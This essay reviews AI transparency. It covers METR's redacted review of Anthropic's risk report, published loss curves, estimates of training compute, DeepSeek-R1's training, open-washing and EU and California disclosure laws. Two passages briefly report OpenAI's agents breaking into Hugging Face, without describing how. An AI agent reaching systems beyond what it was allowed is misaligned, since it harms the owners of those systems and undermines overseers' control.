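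The assessment is still useful, because it tells readers that an outside group saw the evidence and reached a conclusion that Anthropic might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without METR, the public wouldn't have known that the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2 in the public version but, by Brinsa's account, allowed in the private one that it might plausibly be more.

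Readers can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. Even honest experts make mistakes with such material. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report that May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If METR made a similar mistake in the redacted part of its own assessment, nobody outside the two organisations could catch it.

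Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued that September for publishing as much of this evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions, rather than also having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

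Cotra gives three reasons. First, companies need to know one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them, but law and custom make it hard for competitors to share these privately, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Second, outside scientists could help set standards, and they stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. Third, if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other people can tell the good ones from those who are too friendly with the company. Cotra concedes that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

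The first reason conflicts with Anthropic's. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another, while Anthropic redacted material to prevent that. Both could be right if safety practices were always separate from ways of building stronger models. A description of how a company monitors its agents could count as the first and a training method as the second. But a chart of how fast a company's models are improving belongs in both categories, because it is evidence about risk and rivals can also use it to see where they stand.

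### The loss curves

OpenAI published a chart of this kind on 22 November 2026, showing the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. Each would commit not to train past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

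In 2023 OpenAI had cited safety as a reason to keep its figures secret, and now it was citing safety as a reason to publish some. I don't think this is hypocrisy, because the fear had changed. The earlier fear was that other people would learn how to build dangerous models. The newer one is that the leading companies will go too fast, and they can hardly agree on a limit if they all keep their pace secret. A company can also publish a loss figure, which indicates how good a model is, without revealing how to make one. But since safety can be a reason to publish as well as to withhold, a company can't justify secrecy just by mentioning it. The company has to explain which fact would cause which harm, and why that harm outweighs the good that publishing would do.

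OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th token. A probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.69 to the average and a probability of 0.1 contributes about 2.3, so a lower average is better.

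In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) therefore grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

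The change is striking, but the second line covers less than a year of releases. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens usually makes each one harder to predict. An uncorrected switch could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerated the contrast, but it couldn't by itself have produced the steep fall afterwards.

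The chart doesn't explain the acceleration either. It plots loss against dates, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka praised OpenAI's "rare transparency" but wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. The GPT-4 report had plotted loss against compute but hidden the scale.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap it attributes largely to reinforcement learning. A company could therefore obey a limit on loss and still build a much stronger model.

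Anthropic made that objection too but published its own curve anyway on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI's release and a month after METR's redacted assessment. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data and that the company was "responding in kind". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin had guessed that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic had decided within a month that it could publish them after all.

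Nobody can tell from the two curves which company is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Computer code is usually easier to predict than a novel, so a lower loss may just mean an easier test. To set a common limit, the companies would have to agree on a test text and on a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as loss per character. They would also have to keep that text out of their training data, and outsiders would need a way to check this.

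## Can outsiders get the missing facts another way?

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published didn't reveal any model's size or training compute. Outsiders usually have to estimate those figures. The simplest way to estimate compute is the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute in floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must include only the parameters active for each token.

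### Two worked estimates

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes both inputs. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get an answer 18 times too high.

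Readers can check this result against the hardware. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its peak speed at 16-bit precision. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of AI models. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so it used a smaller share of the chips' capacity than this, but the figures are believable.

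The formula covers only pretraining. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3. After pretraining, a short stage taught the model to handle longer texts, and all later training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million total chip-hours.

OpenAI published neither input for GPT-4, so an estimate has to start from a leak. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an article for paying subscribers, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), and its details soon spread online. As summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Most of the parameters were in 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each, and each token passed through two of them. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* adds about 55 billion parameters that every token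 used, which brings the active total to about 280 billion:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 70 times GPT-3's training compute. Epoch AI gets almost the same answer, 2.1 × 10²⁵, from the number of chips and the length of training.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both calculations may depend on the same source. Epoch took its hardware details from secondhand reporting, and the leaked figures also included hardware (about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days). Leaks also contradict one another. A few weeks earlier, the entrepreneur George Hotz had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which gives nearly the same total but a different design. The leaked training cost was $63 million, well below the $100 million-plus that Altman had mentioned, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

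Epoch rates its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "Speculative", a category in which the true figure could be up to 31 times higher or lower. The bottom of that range is only about twice GPT-3's compute. The real uncertainty about GPT-4 is probably smaller, but an estimate this rough is of little use to a scientist.

### Why estimates have got worse

Epoch has estimated compute from test scores when no figures have leaked. It takes models whose compute is known and fits a curve to their scores on each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches the secret model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times too high.

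The method assumes that the secret model's developer used compute about as efficiently as the others did. If the developer has found better training methods, the estimate will be too high. Epoch declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, and also didn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which spend extra compute while answering. The 6 × N × D rule ignores the training stages after pretraining, which is a bigger problem for newer models. Pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI, but developers now put much more compute into later stages.

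In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that outsiders generally overestimated the company's compute and said that some models had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that disclosing this would help competitors, but thought the subject had become too important to keep quiet about. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of that year's Claude models covers some that set new performance records.

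The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But "most" allows exceptions, and a commenter there, Vladimir_Nesov, thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶. The commenter also roughly halved an earlier guess at the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 series. Anthropic's statement doesn't refute Epoch's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for the original Claude Opus 4, because that model came out in 2025. Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model, so nobody can use the statement to plot Claude's abilities against its compute.

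Legislators have reason to want better compute figures because some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's rules for models with "systemic risk" apply above 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's main AI safety law uses 10²⁶. McCandlish said that California's threshold misses some powerful models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, although it expects this to cover more of its own models.

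Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) of Our World in Data, in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that companies should publish the compute for every model because the public needs it to tell whether AI is improving through more chips or better methods. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so progress that depends on them should be slower and easier to predict. Most of the compute figures on their chart are Epoch's indirect estimates, and they warn that these can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that half of the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

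One reader replied to Ritchie that companies would count FLOP in different ways. They probably would, since an operation on 8-bit numbers counts for less than one on 16-bit numbers. But the figures might then be off by a factor of two or four, which is much better than a factor of 30.

### DeepSeek's method and its data

Researchers who can't get the facts about GPT-4 can sometimes study a similar model instead. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' parameters and describes its methods in detail. The V3 report gives equations for the architecture and a breakdown of the training cost, which comes to $5.576 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek warns that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The report gives much less detail about the training data, describing the 14.8 trillion tokens as "diverse and high-quality" without listing the sources.

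DeepSeek's next major model, R1, went through peer review. In September 2025 *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), along with the reviewers' comments. To make a first version, R1-Zero, the researchers started with V3's base model, meaning the model as it stood after pretraining, and gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them on whether they were correct and in the right format. The researchers then compared each score with the rest of its group:

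Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i. Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The researchers didn't show R1-Zero any examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The researchers therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, more examples and a second round of reinforcement learning.

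DeepSeek had released enough for outsiders to test its explanation. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, when the model began to stop and recheck its work much more often. DeepSeek posted an earlier version of the paper in January 2025, and Zichen Liu and colleagues replied within two months in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They ran the base model and found that it already wrote passages in which it rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for o1, because OpenAI hasn't released o1's base model.

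Guo and colleagues released only samples of R1's training data, with statistics on the rest. During the review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data might include text generated by those models. Peer review put that answer on the record, but the reviewers couldn't check it without the full data.

### Llama and "open-washing"

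Companies often call a model open source when they have released little more than its parameters. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University call this "open-washing". In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) they compared more than 40 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licence, and placed Meta's Llama models near the bottom. They also noted that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, which gives companies a legal reason to want the label.

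The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer has to release the parameters, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 2 did not qualify. Critics thought the definition was too lenient because a developer can meet it without releasing the data itself.

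Meta deserves some credit for its 2024 report on Llama 3, which gave the size of the largest model (405 billion parameters), the number of tokens (15.6 trillion) and the compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). But in April 2025 it released Llama 4 with a blog post and a model card instead of a technical report. The card gave parameter and token counts, so readers could estimate the compute, but it explained little about how Meta had built the models. Meta had also entered one version of Llama 4 in a popular chatbot ranking and released another. People who downloaded the public version noticed that it behaved differently, and being able to check this is one advantage of having the parameters.

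### Fully documented models

A few groups have released nearly everything. BigScience, a project involving more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022, eight months before the GPT-4 report. The researchers released the parameters, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and documented a training corpus covering 46 human languages. Luccioni and two colleagues used the project's records to calculate that the electricity for training had caused about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 50 tonnes when they included other sources such as equipment manufacturing. Luccioni later asked OpenAI for the same kind of figure for GPT-4.

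EleutherAI's Pythia paper, published in April 2023, accompanied the release of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All were trained on data in a known order, and each came with 154 checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues used this to study memorisation. They gave a model 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it could reproduce the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were scattered through the training order about as evenly as chance would predict, so moving private text to the beginning or end of training is unlikely to help much in keeping a model from memorising it.

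LLM360, a project by a group of companies and a university in Abu Dhabi, followed in December 2023 with two models of 7 billion parameters. For one of them, Amber, it released 360 checkpoints and the data used to train it before each one. The researchers used these to track how memorisation changed during training.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the first OLMo model in February 2024 with its code, checkpoints and a corpus of 3 trillion tokens. In April 2025 the institute added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. In one example, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found a line of its arithmetic in the training data. The model may have copied the line or worked it out independently, but the match gives researchers something specific to investigate. Nobody outside OpenAI can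 do this with a GPT-4 exam answer.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones. The largest version of Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 10²⁴ FLOP, or a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic mentioned. Olmo 3 competed with other downloadable models of its size but was well behind the best closed models when it appeared. Researchers can use it to learn how memorisation works, and some of that probably applies to larger models, but they can't use it to find out whether GPT-4 had seen a particular exam question.

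### What the law makes companies disclose

The EU's AI Act lets regulators obtain all the facts missing from the GPT-4 report, but it doesn't give scientists or the public the same access. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, number of parameters, origin of the training data, training compute and energy used. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets it contains. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

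The public gets only the summary of training content, which doesn't have to include the model's size or compute. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires a public summary of training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material and how the developer cleaned it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI was appealing as of October.

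Early disclosures under the law have been vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. The GPT-4 report had already mentioned public and licensed data, so the disclosure adds little to what OpenAI volunteered in 2023. Orr complains that copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work, and borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for such documents.

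Orr doubts that longer lists would fix this, because a list of contents doesn't explain why a company chose them. For instance, companies don't disclose how their web crawlers decide which pages to collect, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Those reasons matter to someone who wants to challenge a company's decisions, but a researcher checking for contamination only needs a way to search the text. The Allen Institute provides one for OLMo, though neither law requires it.
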